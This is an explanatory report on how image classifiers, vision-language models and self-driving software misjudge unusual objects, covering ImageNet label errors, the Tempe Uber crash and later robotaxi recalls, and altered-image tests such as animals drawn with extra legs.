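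ViT-3B scored zero because the images were all ones it had misclassified. The other three models used to select the images got 9, 19 and 24 right. The best was a version of CoCa that had never trained on ImageNet's labels, although it was less accurate than the others on the ordinary images.

Most older classifiers, going back to AlexNet in 2012, got between 10 and 25 of the images right. The team had used four other models to choose the images, which put those four at a disadvantage, so these scores don't mean that the older classifiers were as good at recognizing things. Among newer models that the team had not used in the selection, a version of CoCa with further training on ImageNet got 42 right. Another model in 2022 could therefore already avoid errors that had looked persistent across several strong models that year.

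The test is too small for fine comparisons. A score of 42 out of 68 (62%) has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. The team recommends reading the mistakes instead of ranking models by the total. In their example, one model gets 40 right and makes only minor mistakes, while another gets 55 right and makes only major ones. The first might well be the better choice for some purposes.

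### Sorting errors automatically

It takes a trained panel a lot of time to review even one very accurate model, and a less accurate one makes far more mistakes. Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that does most of the sorting, which is how they could compare 962 models. The program tries the mildest explanation first and stops at the first that fits:

1. It accepts answers that mean the same as the label or include it. "Tusker" is right for an African elephant, but "African elephant" is not always right for a tusker, which could be a boar.
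2. It accepts any other label that human reviewers have approved for the image.
3. It calls the mistake fine-grained if the answer and a correct label belong to the same group of similar classes. The team defined 161 such groups by hand, according to whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse the members.
4. It looks for an out-of-vocabulary object that resembles the model's answer.
5. It checks whether the image is on the 2022 panel's list of non-prototypical examples.
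6. It calls the mistake a spurious correlation if the answer and a correct label often appear in the same pictures. For example, a model answered "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains with no skis in it.

Anything left over is an unexplained failure, which the team treats as the most severe kind.

The fourth step, the most elaborate, uses CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures and text match. The program finds the ten training images most similar to the misclassified one and checks whether any belongs to the same group as the predicted class. If so, it collects related names from WordNet, including names that ImageNet lacks, and uses CLIP to pick the best match. In one case the label was "suit" and the model predicted "bicycle-built-for-two". Four of the ten similar images were in the same group as "bicycle-built-for-two", and the best-matching name was "safety bicycle",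 which is not an ImageNet class. The program therefore treated the picture as containing an ordinary bicycle and the prediction as the nearest available class.

The fifth step still depends entirely on people. Peychev's team found no good way to define an unusual member of a class, so the program looks the image up in the panel's list. That list has only 36 images and includes only ones that ViT-3B or Greedy Soups got wrong, so a very strange stove that both models got right isn't counted as unusual.

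Peychev and colleagues also compared the program's verdicts on ViT-3B with the panel's:

| Panel's type | Mistakes | Program agreed | Program chose another type | Program found no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 | 25 |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | 54 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

The program's classifications matched the panel's for 73.1% of the mistakes, excluding the 62 it could not explain. Most of the matches were fine-grained mistakes. Only seven of the 52 spurious correlations matched, so the program's counts for that type should be treated with caution. Some of the disagreement comes from the order of the program's steps, which always assigns a mistake that fits two types to the milder one. The team inspected the 85 mismatches and found the panel's choice clearly better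 in 32.

In the program's results for the 962 models, every type of error closely followed overall accuracy except errors on non-prototypical examples. Models that were better on average were not reliably better on these images. This fits the idea that average scores reveal little about unusual objects, but the evidence is thin because there were so few images, all chosen because one of two particular models had failed on them.

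### How bad labels imitate bad understanding

Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that all 66 classifiers in one group, each trained on ImageNet's labels, were marked wrong on the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images. Among those with a definite verdict in the new labels from Volkov's team, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% showed several labelled objects. Only 11%, about 200 images, had a correct label and a single labelled object that none of the models could name. Most of the 1,892 shared errors are therefore not evidence that the models lack a concept.

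Many of the wrong labels come from how ImageNet's builders collected them. They searched the web for a class name and asked people whether the class was in the picture. Someone who sees a feather boa and is asked only whether it is a "quill" may well say yes. Beyer and colleagues found a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car" for this reason. A few classes are also practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a model can be marked wrong for choosing the other name for the same thing.

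To avoid this, Beyer's team showed people several candidate labels at once, supplied by six classifiers. When all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it, which settled about half of the images. For each of the others, five people judged up to eight labels at a time, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team set aside the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left.

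The original labels, scored as if they were a model's answers, matched the new labels 90.02% of the time. Two classifiers, BiT-L and Noisy Student, scored 90.54% and 90.55%, so by 2020 the best models were already slightly more accurate than the labels used to evaluate them.

Bad labels can also make a model look better than it is. More than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", a model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the recorded one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. It had apparently learned which of the correct labels ImageNet's builders tended to record, which is a fact about the dataset rather than about computers.

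### Multimodal models under different labels and rules

Vision-language models mostly learn from other data, so they have less opportunity to pick up these habits. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and compared models under the old and new labels. The last column below covers 1,894 images that have one new label, different from the original:

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Images with one new, different label |
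|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | 36.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

The first four are vision-language models. SigLIP 2 matches pictures to class names, and EVA-02 is the ImageNet-trained classifier. GPT-4o was 13.7 points behind EVA-02 under the original labels and 7.7 points behind under the new ones, so nearly half of the gap came from the labels. On the images in the last column, the order reverses and EVA-02 comes last of the six, presumably because its training labels have the same faults as the test labels.

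The improvement is partly due to a scoring rule. About 4.3% of the images show nothing on ImageNet's list, and the team counted every answer to those as correct. A model previously marked wrong on all of them would gain about 4.3 points without recognizing anything better. But the rule applied to every model, and it cannot explain the results in the last column, which excludes those images. Newer models also benefit from better labels, as GPT-5.4 did from those by Volkov's team.

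New labels can be wrong too. Kisel's team asked trained annotators to recheck images where they had replaced an incorrect label and GPT-4o disagreed with the replacement. The annotators saw the competing answers in random order, without their sources. For images with one new label, they adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside another, in 52.6% of cases. Some pictures don't contain enough information for anyone to identify the object. Volkov and colleagues corrected "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a nearly identical American snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

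The rule for matching answers to classes can change the ranking too. The next table keeps the labels and pictures the same and adds a compromise between the full list and the free answer, in which a text encoder also matches off-list names to the closest class:

| Model | Full list, exact match required | Full list, closest name accepted | Free answer, closest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
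| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% |

LLaVA-OneVision is almost 20 points behind InternVL3.5 under the first rule but ahead of it under the last. An evaluator who used only the first rule would conclude that LLaVA-OneVision fails to recognize many objects it can in fact name.

Smaller choices in how a model is tested also affect its accuracy. When Kisel's team asked LLaVA-OneVision for a class's number instead of its name, its accuracy on 625 images fell from 42.6% to 7.7% under the original labels, although its ability to recognize the objects obviously hadn't changed. GPT-4o received images ten at a time, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten came from the same class. Models tended to give every image in such a group the same answer, so one correct identification could make all ten answers correct.

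### The weasel classes

Wildlife is so hard to label that Kisel and colleagues left most of it out of the 625 classes. They tested four classes from the weasel family separately, using an expert's labels. Some of the trouble with these classes comes from ambiguous names. "Weasel" can mean one small species or, in American English, the whole family, and more than half of the pictures in that class were mislabeled. "Polecat" can also mean a skunk, and only about a third of its pictures show the European polecat that ImageNet's definition refers to. Almost every "black-footed ferret" was a domestic ferret, so the team renamed the class.

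This is how often two models named the animal correctly, first according to the original labels and then according to the expert's:

| Class | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, expert | EVA-02, original | EVA-02, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 46% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Mink | 94% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Polecat | 10% | 18% | 60% | 82% |
| Domestic ferret (was "black-footed ferret") | 92% | 100% | 74% | 60% |

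Both models seem poor at recognizing weasels when scored against the original labels, but they miss none when scored against the correct ones, so the apparent errors came entirely from the test's labels. The expert labeled only 159 images in all, but a change from 46% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

GPT-4o's trouble with polecats, by contrast, remains after the labels are fixed, as one would expect if the model can't tell a polecat from its relatives. But the trouble may be partly that the images don't show enough to identify the animal. The European polecat is the ancestor of the domestic ferret, the two can interbreed, and people often tell them apart by where the animal is rather than how it looks.

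EVA-02's accuracy on domestic ferrets falls when it is scored against the expert's corrected labels. The expert moved some images into that class from other classes, and EVA-02 probably still gives them the kind of label it was trained on. On the 47 images where the expert rejected the original label, EVA-02 was right 57% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest SigLIP 2.

The original "black-footed ferret" class contained almost no black-footed ferrets, so a model's score on it could not show whether the model can recognize one. A classifier that scored well had learned to give the name of an endangered wild species to pet ferrets.

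## Road vehicles that fit no single category

What a self-driving car's software calls an object can affect where it expects the object to go next, and therefore whether the car brakes. The software also tracks each object over time, often using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as well as cameras. An evaluator therefore has to find out both what the software called an object and how it expected the object to move. In four incidents between 2018 and 2023, the software sometimes got one right and the other wrong.

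### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV that was testing Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had computed in the last few seconds before the crash.

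According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software got from a detected object to a reaction in four steps:

1. It labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
2. It gave the object a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.
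3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to predict where the object would go.
4. If a predicted path crossed the car's own path, it changed the car's course or speed.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. This is what it computed for the woman, who was walking from the left side of the road towards the car's lane on the right:

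| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
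| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Until the last 1.5 seconds, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. This was partly because of the labels, since "vehicle" and "bicycle" both implied travel along a lane and "other" implied no travel at all. But the software also discarded the sensors' record of her steady sideways movement each time it relabelled her. Even when a label lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal of following the lane and predicted that she would follow it.

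Even the correct label might not have been enough. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and there was none where she crossed. It could predict a pedestrian's path from their measured speed, but only if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian.

The NTSB said the system failed to label her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its design made no allowance for people who do that. There is little evidence that the bicycle confused the software, although a person walking beside a bicycle has some of the visible features of a cyclist. Nobody reported testing the software on the same scene without the bicycle. If the NTSB is right, the fault was in a sense worse than confusion over an odd object, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day.

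After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. Uber reported that it would have labelled the woman a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the newer version included many other changes, so the result doesn't show how much difference the tracking history made by itself.

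The labels were only one part of what went wrong. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The report lists several contributing causes, including Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its poor oversight of operators, and its failure to address the complacency that comes from supervising automation. The others are the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

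Other parts of the design removed the remaining protection. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just soften it. Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

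A rough calculation, ignoring processing delays, shows that a correct prediction when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, would have left just enough room to stop, even with all the other faults in place. The car was then about 50 metres away. The software could plan for braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, but took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate because it limited how abruptly braking could build up. Within those limits, a stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres. When the software first predicted that she would be directly in the car's path, the car was about 22 metres away.

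### A bus that bends and a pickup facing backwards

Five years later, a driverless car from another company, Cruise, hit an unusual vehicle that its software had identified correctly. In San Francisco on 23 March 2023, the car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car was going about 10 mph, and no one was injured.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had detected both sections of the bus and recognized that it could bend. As the bus pulled out from a stop, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting where the hidden front section would go, and predicted that the rear would follow. When the bus slowed down, the software still predicted that it would keep moving, so the car braked too late.

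The software correctly identified the bus and its two connected sections, but it relied on a guess about the front section, which it could no longer see, instead of a measurement of the rear section directly ahead. The connection works in both directions, so if the rear is slowing down, the front must be too, but the software did not make that inference. A cruder program that treated the back of the bus as a plain moving box might well have braked sooner. An evaluator who had asked what the object was and whether it could bend would have got two correct answers, even though the software was about to hit the bus.

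The fault also depended on timing. The software had to detect both sections of the bus and then lose sight of the front one completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of that. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, an update that January had introduced the responsible feature. Cruise replaced the software on all 300 affected systems two days after the collision. Its cars had driven over a million miles without anyone at the wheel, and it reported no other collision of this kind. A fault this narrow would be very hard to find by testing the software on photographs of buses, even if many of them were articulated.

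In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, two self-driving Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, with its front wheels at the rear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes those wheels as steered well to one side. The pickup therefore travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane on the right. The first Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car then hit the pickup. Neither car had passengers, and no one was injured.

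In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributed both collisions to its software mispredicting how the pickup would move, because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions a wrong label or describes the path that the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as a towed vehicle normally would, which would mean that it understood towing but not this odd case of it. Or it may have predicted that the pickup would drive off in the direction it was facing, which would mean that it treated the pickup as a vehicle moving under its own power.

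The second collision adds only limited evidence. The recall covered both cars' software, and they met the same object in the same position, so the same error was to be expected. The second collision does rule out a momentary glitch in one car's sensors, but it does not show how often cars meet such a combination, which Waymo called exceptionally rare. The company began installing a fix nine days later and eventually recalled the earlier software on 444 vehicles.

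A human driver might have been just as puzzled about why the pickup was at an angle, but could see that it had been moving that way for a while and would probably continue. In Tempe and San Francisco, assumptions about how each kind of object moves overrode the movement the sensors had recorded. Waymo's description suggests something similar happened in Phoenix, but it isn't detailed enough to be sure.

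### A horse-drawn carriage on a Tesla's screen

In August 2022, a Swiss YouTuber posted a video of his Tesla following a horse-drawn carriage outside Zurich. According to Business Insider's *Video appears to show a Tesla's Autopilot system confusing horse-drawn carriage*, the car's screen, which draws the surrounding traffic for the driver, showed the carriage as a car, a person, a person walking behind a car, a person walking behind a truck, and a truck. At one point the truck on the screen spun around as if about to drive into the Tesla head-on.

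Of the four incidents, this one has the clearest misnaming and the weakest evidence that anything went wrong with the driving. The screen shows only some of what the software computes. Two months before the video, Elluswamy (2022), a member of Tesla's Autopilot team, told researchers in *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote* that the vehicles on the display, with their positions, directions and speeds, came from neural networks running in the car. He also described a second system that tracks the space objects occupy, whatever they are, but the display did not show its output.

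The Tesla near Zurich might therefore have drawn a spinning truck while another part of its software correctly registered something large ahead, moving at the pace of a horse. Or the spinning might have come from a wrong estimate of direction that the driving software also used. The video doesn't show which happened. It's also unclear which software the car was running. Business Insider calls it Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, whereas OECD's *Tesla FSD AI Misclassifies Horse-Drawn Carriage as Truck During Test Drive* (2022), a machine-written summary, calls it the more advanced Full Self-Driving beta. The summary mentions no accident. The driver stayed behind the carriage because he couldn't pass, so the video doesn't show what the software would have done if it had needed to avoid the carriage.

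We also don't know whether Tesla's label set included carriages. If it didn't, "truck" may just have been the nearest available label for a large thing on wheels, as "hamster" was for the chinchilla in ImageNet. Later changes to the display make this plausible. Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* describes an update to the Full Self-Driving beta after which the screen showed a pile of debris for any object the car detected but couldn't identify. Tesla added a picture of a horse much later. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD now detects and visualizes horses on driver display* dates its wider release to late January 2026 and reports that large animals had often appeared as generic vehicles or dogs before that.

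A short label set would explain why none of the names was right, but not why the names kept changing or why the truck spun. Someone who had never seen a carriage and had to choose from "car", "truck" and "person" would probably pick one and stick with it, because they would see that it was still the same object. The changes are therefore better evidence of what the software understood than the word "truck" is. In Tempe, changes like these erased an object's tracking history, but nobody has shown that they did so in the Tesla.

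### Driving around things without a name

One way to deal with rare road users is to add more labels. *Second-Stage Vision Adds Needed Context to Unique Scenarios* (Buehler, 2023) describes how Motional, another developer of self-driving cars, does this with a second classifier. The first stage detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar and sorts them into broad types such as pedestrian, car and truck. A tracker then links the detections of each object over time. The second stage crops the object from the last few camera images and classifies specific details, such as whether a vehicle has flashing lights or whether a person is directing traffic. The results go to the software that predicts movement and plans the car's route.

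Fire engines and ambulances are rare in ordinary driving, so Motional shows the classifier rare types more often in training than they occur on the road. The team also looks for images on which the classifier is uncertain, has people label them, and retrains it. This should work well for kinds of rare object that somebody has thought to ask about. It is less likely to help with a pickup being towed at an angle, unless a developer has already added a question about towing. Choosing images by uncertainty also misses objects that the classifier misnames with confidence.

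Tesla's occupancy network, by contrast, tracks occupied space without naming the objects in it. It combines the images from all eight cameras, divides the space around the car into small blocks, and estimates the probability that each block is occupied. It also estimates how the occupied blocks are moving, since a car that treated everything ahead as stationary would brake for traffic that was about to move out of its way.

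Elluswamy said the team first intended the occupancy network only for stationary things such as walls and trees, because a separate network already handled moving objects. Then a test car encountered a pickup truck that looked like a fence. While the truck was moving on the highway, the software classified it as a truck, but after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the network for moving objects no longer classified it as a moving object. Both networks could miss an object like that, so the team had the occupancy network cover everything. In another of his examples, the older network failed to identify the type of vehicle crossing the road, but the occupancy network still detected the space the vehicle filled, including the parts that stuck out, and its speed.

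This approach seems well suited to the case of the woman in Tempe, since a car has reason to brake for any solid object crossing the road at walking pace, whatever its name. It is limited, though, because a person standing at the kerb and a post of about the same size fill similar amounts of space, but only the person may step into the road. Elluswamy noted that the network's output can include object types to help the car choose how to react. By August 2022, when the carriage video appeared, he was writing in a post reproduced by Teslarati that these predictions already prevented many collisions. That makes it more likely that a Tesla could avoid an object mislabelled on its screen, but it doesn't establish what software the car near Zurich was running.

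According to *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), Tesla has since moved to a single neural network that takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. The network doesn't have to list the surrounding objects first, though developers can still have it output such a list. Like a vision-language model, it can also generate plain-language explanations of its decisions. It can reason in words before acting in a difficult situation, but this takes time, so the car does it only where necessary. Tesla made the change partly because passing a fixed list of objects and positions to the route-planning software loses information, such as how uncertain those detections are.

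Elluswamy showed the system waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road and, in another case, backing up and driving around geese that were standing still. The system must have picked up on more than the birds' type to behave differently towards the two groups. But the company chose these examples, and a few successes don't show how often the system fails with animals or odd vehicles.

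The design also changes what an evaluator can learn from a wrong label. In Uber's software, the label helped determine the predicted path, so investigators could trace the effect of each relabelling. In Tesla's newer system, the label is a by-product, so mislabelling a carriage as a truck may have no effect on the steering. An evaluator has to test the driving as well as the labels, because the car might pass too close to the horse even when the network labels the carriage correctly.

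Ordinary driving is a poor test of this because most of it is uneventful. Elluswamy said that Tesla builds test sets that deliberately cover rare situations and reruns old failures with newer versions of the network. It also uses a neural-network simulator that generates video for all of the car's cameras and responds to the car's actions. In one test, the team took a recording of a car staying in its lane and used the simulator to make the car cut across instead. The simulator might let developers study many encounters with a carriage. However, if it has learned little about how carriages move, a car that passes the test may be well prepared only for simulated carriages.

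### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recall reports are a skewed sample of errors. A car that mistakes a carriage for a truck but follows it safely will not cause a recall, so the reports can't show how common such mistakes are. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong after the software has recognized an object.

In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software included features to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how it predicted other road users' intentions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car. The cars had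 recognized the bus well enough to yield to it, but they started moving again because the software misjudged the situation.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry, citing a large number of reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses (NHTSA, 2026). School buses are common in the United States, so an evaluator who tested only unusual vehicles would have missed this problem.

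NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another case of correct detection followed by the wrong response. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane, possibly too deep to cross, might slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars driving at speed into construction zones on freeways, but the cause is less clear. Waymo said the software might fail to recognize the zone, give too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. These failures could look exactly the same to an outside observer.

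Waymo's two most recent recalls, issued on the same day, cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that one concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Motional's second classifier includes a question about people directing traffic, but answering it correctly would solve only part of the hand-signal problem, because the car also has to work out what the officer wants and for how long.

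A recall by Zoox, a robotaxi operator, shows why it is risky to blame a failure on an object's strangeness, since this failure did not require the other car to be unusual. In April 2025, one of Zoox's cars collided with an ordinary passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the Zoox software could predict too confidently that the other car would continue into the Zoox car's lane, and plan a route that left no time to react when it didn't.

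The second recall involves a rarer sight, a person lying on the ground right beside a Zoox vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) warns that a stopped or barely moving vehicle might set off without continuing to detect the person. Someone lying down is an atypical pedestrian, but the problem arose only at certain positions immediately next to the vehicle, so the person's location may have mattered as much as their posture. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to compare people standing and lying in the same places.

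## Altered and blended objects as tests

Edited pictures make it easy to run controlled comparisons that are hard to stage in real scenes, such as having people stand and lie in the same places on a road. An evaluator changes one thing about a familiar object and leaves the rest alone. A model that says a chicken has two legs may have counted them, or it may have recognized a chicken and recalled how many legs chickens have. Both methods give "two" on an ordinary photograph, so the correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. If the picture shows a chicken with three legs, counting gives three and recall gives two.

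The particular wrong answer also matters, because "two" points to recall, whereas "four" would suggest that the model tried to count and failed. Researchers call such pictures counterfactual images.

### A bird without a bill

In an early test, described in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a photograph of a bird. They were studying a type of classifier that first predicts a bird's attributes, such as bill colour, and then uses them to predict the species. They had trained the attribute-predicting part on photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. With the bill removed, the model still predicted with high confidence that the bill was black, shorter than the head and all-purpose in shape. It remained confident about two of these attributes even when the whole head was removed.

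The training labels probably explain this. They record that a photograph contains a black bill but not where the bill is. If black bills usually occur with another feature, the model can get the label right by detecting that feature instead. Ordinary test photographs won't reveal the problem, because the two features occur together there too.

A single edited bird is weak evidence, but the team also tested the explanation with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. In one training set, a ring and a many-sided ball always appeared together. On new scenes where they appeared independently, the model was right about the ring 99.5% of the time but about the ball only 43.1% of the time. It had apparently learned to detect the ring and used it as a stand-in for the ball.

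### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, added parts instead, and tested vision-language models on a much larger set of pictures called VLMBias. They made the animal pictures in four steps:

1. o4-mini, an OpenAI model, listed 100 well-known animals.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, generated a side view of each one.
3. The same Google model added one leg to each animal, in four separate attempts.
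4. The team inspected the results and kept one picture per animal, provided that the extra leg was clearly visible.

This left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The team saved each picture at three sizes, which made 273 images, and asked about each in two ways: "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

| Model | Correct, birds | Correct, mammals | Correct, all | Gave the usual number |
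|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.07% | 11.03% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| o3 | 0% | 1.23% | 0.92% | 93.77% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0.25% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Average | 1.01% | 2.50% | 2.12% | 94.14% |

The usual number of legs made up 94.14% of all answers, or about 96% of the wrong ones. Random miscounting would not produce that pattern. The team had also checked the five models on 66 unaltered pictures from across the benchmark, and all of them answered every question correctly. This establishes that the models knew the usual numbers, but not that they could count legs, since they could have answered from memory.

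The full benchmark has 1,392 images and covers six more subjects: logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The five models averaged 17.05% over the seven subjects. The illusion questions raised this average somewhat, because they had yes-or-no answers and the models got about half of them right, as they would have by guessing.

The grid results are the most surprising, because the team invented the patterns and the models can't have memorized them. The number of marks in a cell rises steadily towards the centre of the grid, except in one odd cell, and the models had to say how many marks that cell contains. They were right 22.44% of the time, while 43.45% of their answers fitted the surrounding pattern. An expectation formed from the rest of the picture can therefore also lead to a wrong count.

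The scores on altered logos measure accuracy on pictures that the team designed to be difficult, not how often models misread altered logos in general. In early trials, some models correctly counted four stripes on an altered Adidas logo against a white background. The team then made the task harder by placing altered logos on shoes and cars, where accuracy was 17.57% and 0.44%, respectively. The logos on cars were also much smaller.

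### Checking the pictures and the questions

The models' errors would mean little if the extra legs were hard to see, so Vo and colleagues tested 78 people, who each saw ten animals, five of them altered. People who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds answered correctly for 50% of the altered animals, and those who had two seconds answered correctly for 93.75%. Unlike the models, though, these people had reason to look for extra legs, because half of their pictures showed an altered animal.

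Image size made little difference. Average accuracy on the whole benchmark was 15.43% for the smallest images and 18.28% for the largest. Accuracy also barely changed across five runs of two of the models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed on the images too, so the errors weren't due to a quirk of Google's generator that only Google's own models would miss.

The team then showed the models the original and the altered animal together and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", but the models gave it only 11.76% of the time, much less often than if they had guessed at random.

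Removing the background helped more than any other change the team made to the pictures. Accuracy across the seven subjects rose to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The team concluded that familiar surroundings prompt the usual answer. But isolating the altered part also makes it easier to find, which may explain some of the improvement.

Instructions to look carefully hardly helped. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised overall accuracy by 1.87 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals from 2.12% to 2.80%.

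The team also tried o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run code to crop and enlarge the pictures. Its accuracy on the largest images rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, partly because it used these tools on just 29.66% of the questions. Low tool use wasn't the main problem on the animal questions, since the model used tools on 39.56% of them but answered only 8.33% correctly.

Models trained to point at each object they count did far better. Moondream-2B, a tiny model by current standards, was right 74.36% of the time on the animals. Molmo-72B was right 48.90% of the time overall and 90.11% of the time when it pointed. The pictures therefore contain enough information to count the legs, and training a model to mark each leg works much better than asking it to be careful.

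### Later scores

Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 when it came out. It answered 84.72% of the chess questions correctly but only 4.76% of the questions about legs, which shows that a model can do well on one kind of altered picture and badly on another.

More recent scores come from the Chinese company ByteDance, which ran the whole benchmark on its own models and on competitors'. The table combines figures from ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and the results page for the successor model, *Seed2.0*. The newest models in the table date from early 2026.

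| Model | Score on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% |

ByteDance's previous model, Seed1.5-VL, scored 26.5%, so the company's results improved quickly. The failure is evidently not inherent to vision-language models. But the company gives no separate score for animals, and a model could do well overall and still miss the extra legs. The pictures have also been public since 2025, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones. These scores also can't be compared directly with the earlier average of 17.05%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.02% in the original test and 24.3% in ByteDance's table, which suggests that the scoring differed.

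### Ordinary objects at odd angles

An evaluator can also rotate an object without altering it. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, took 3D models of 51 kinds of object from ImageNet's classes and generated 180 random rotations of each. For each object, the team chose an upright view, an unusual pose that EfficientNet, a strong classifier, recognized and, where there was one, an unusual pose that it got wrong. This gave 147 pictures.

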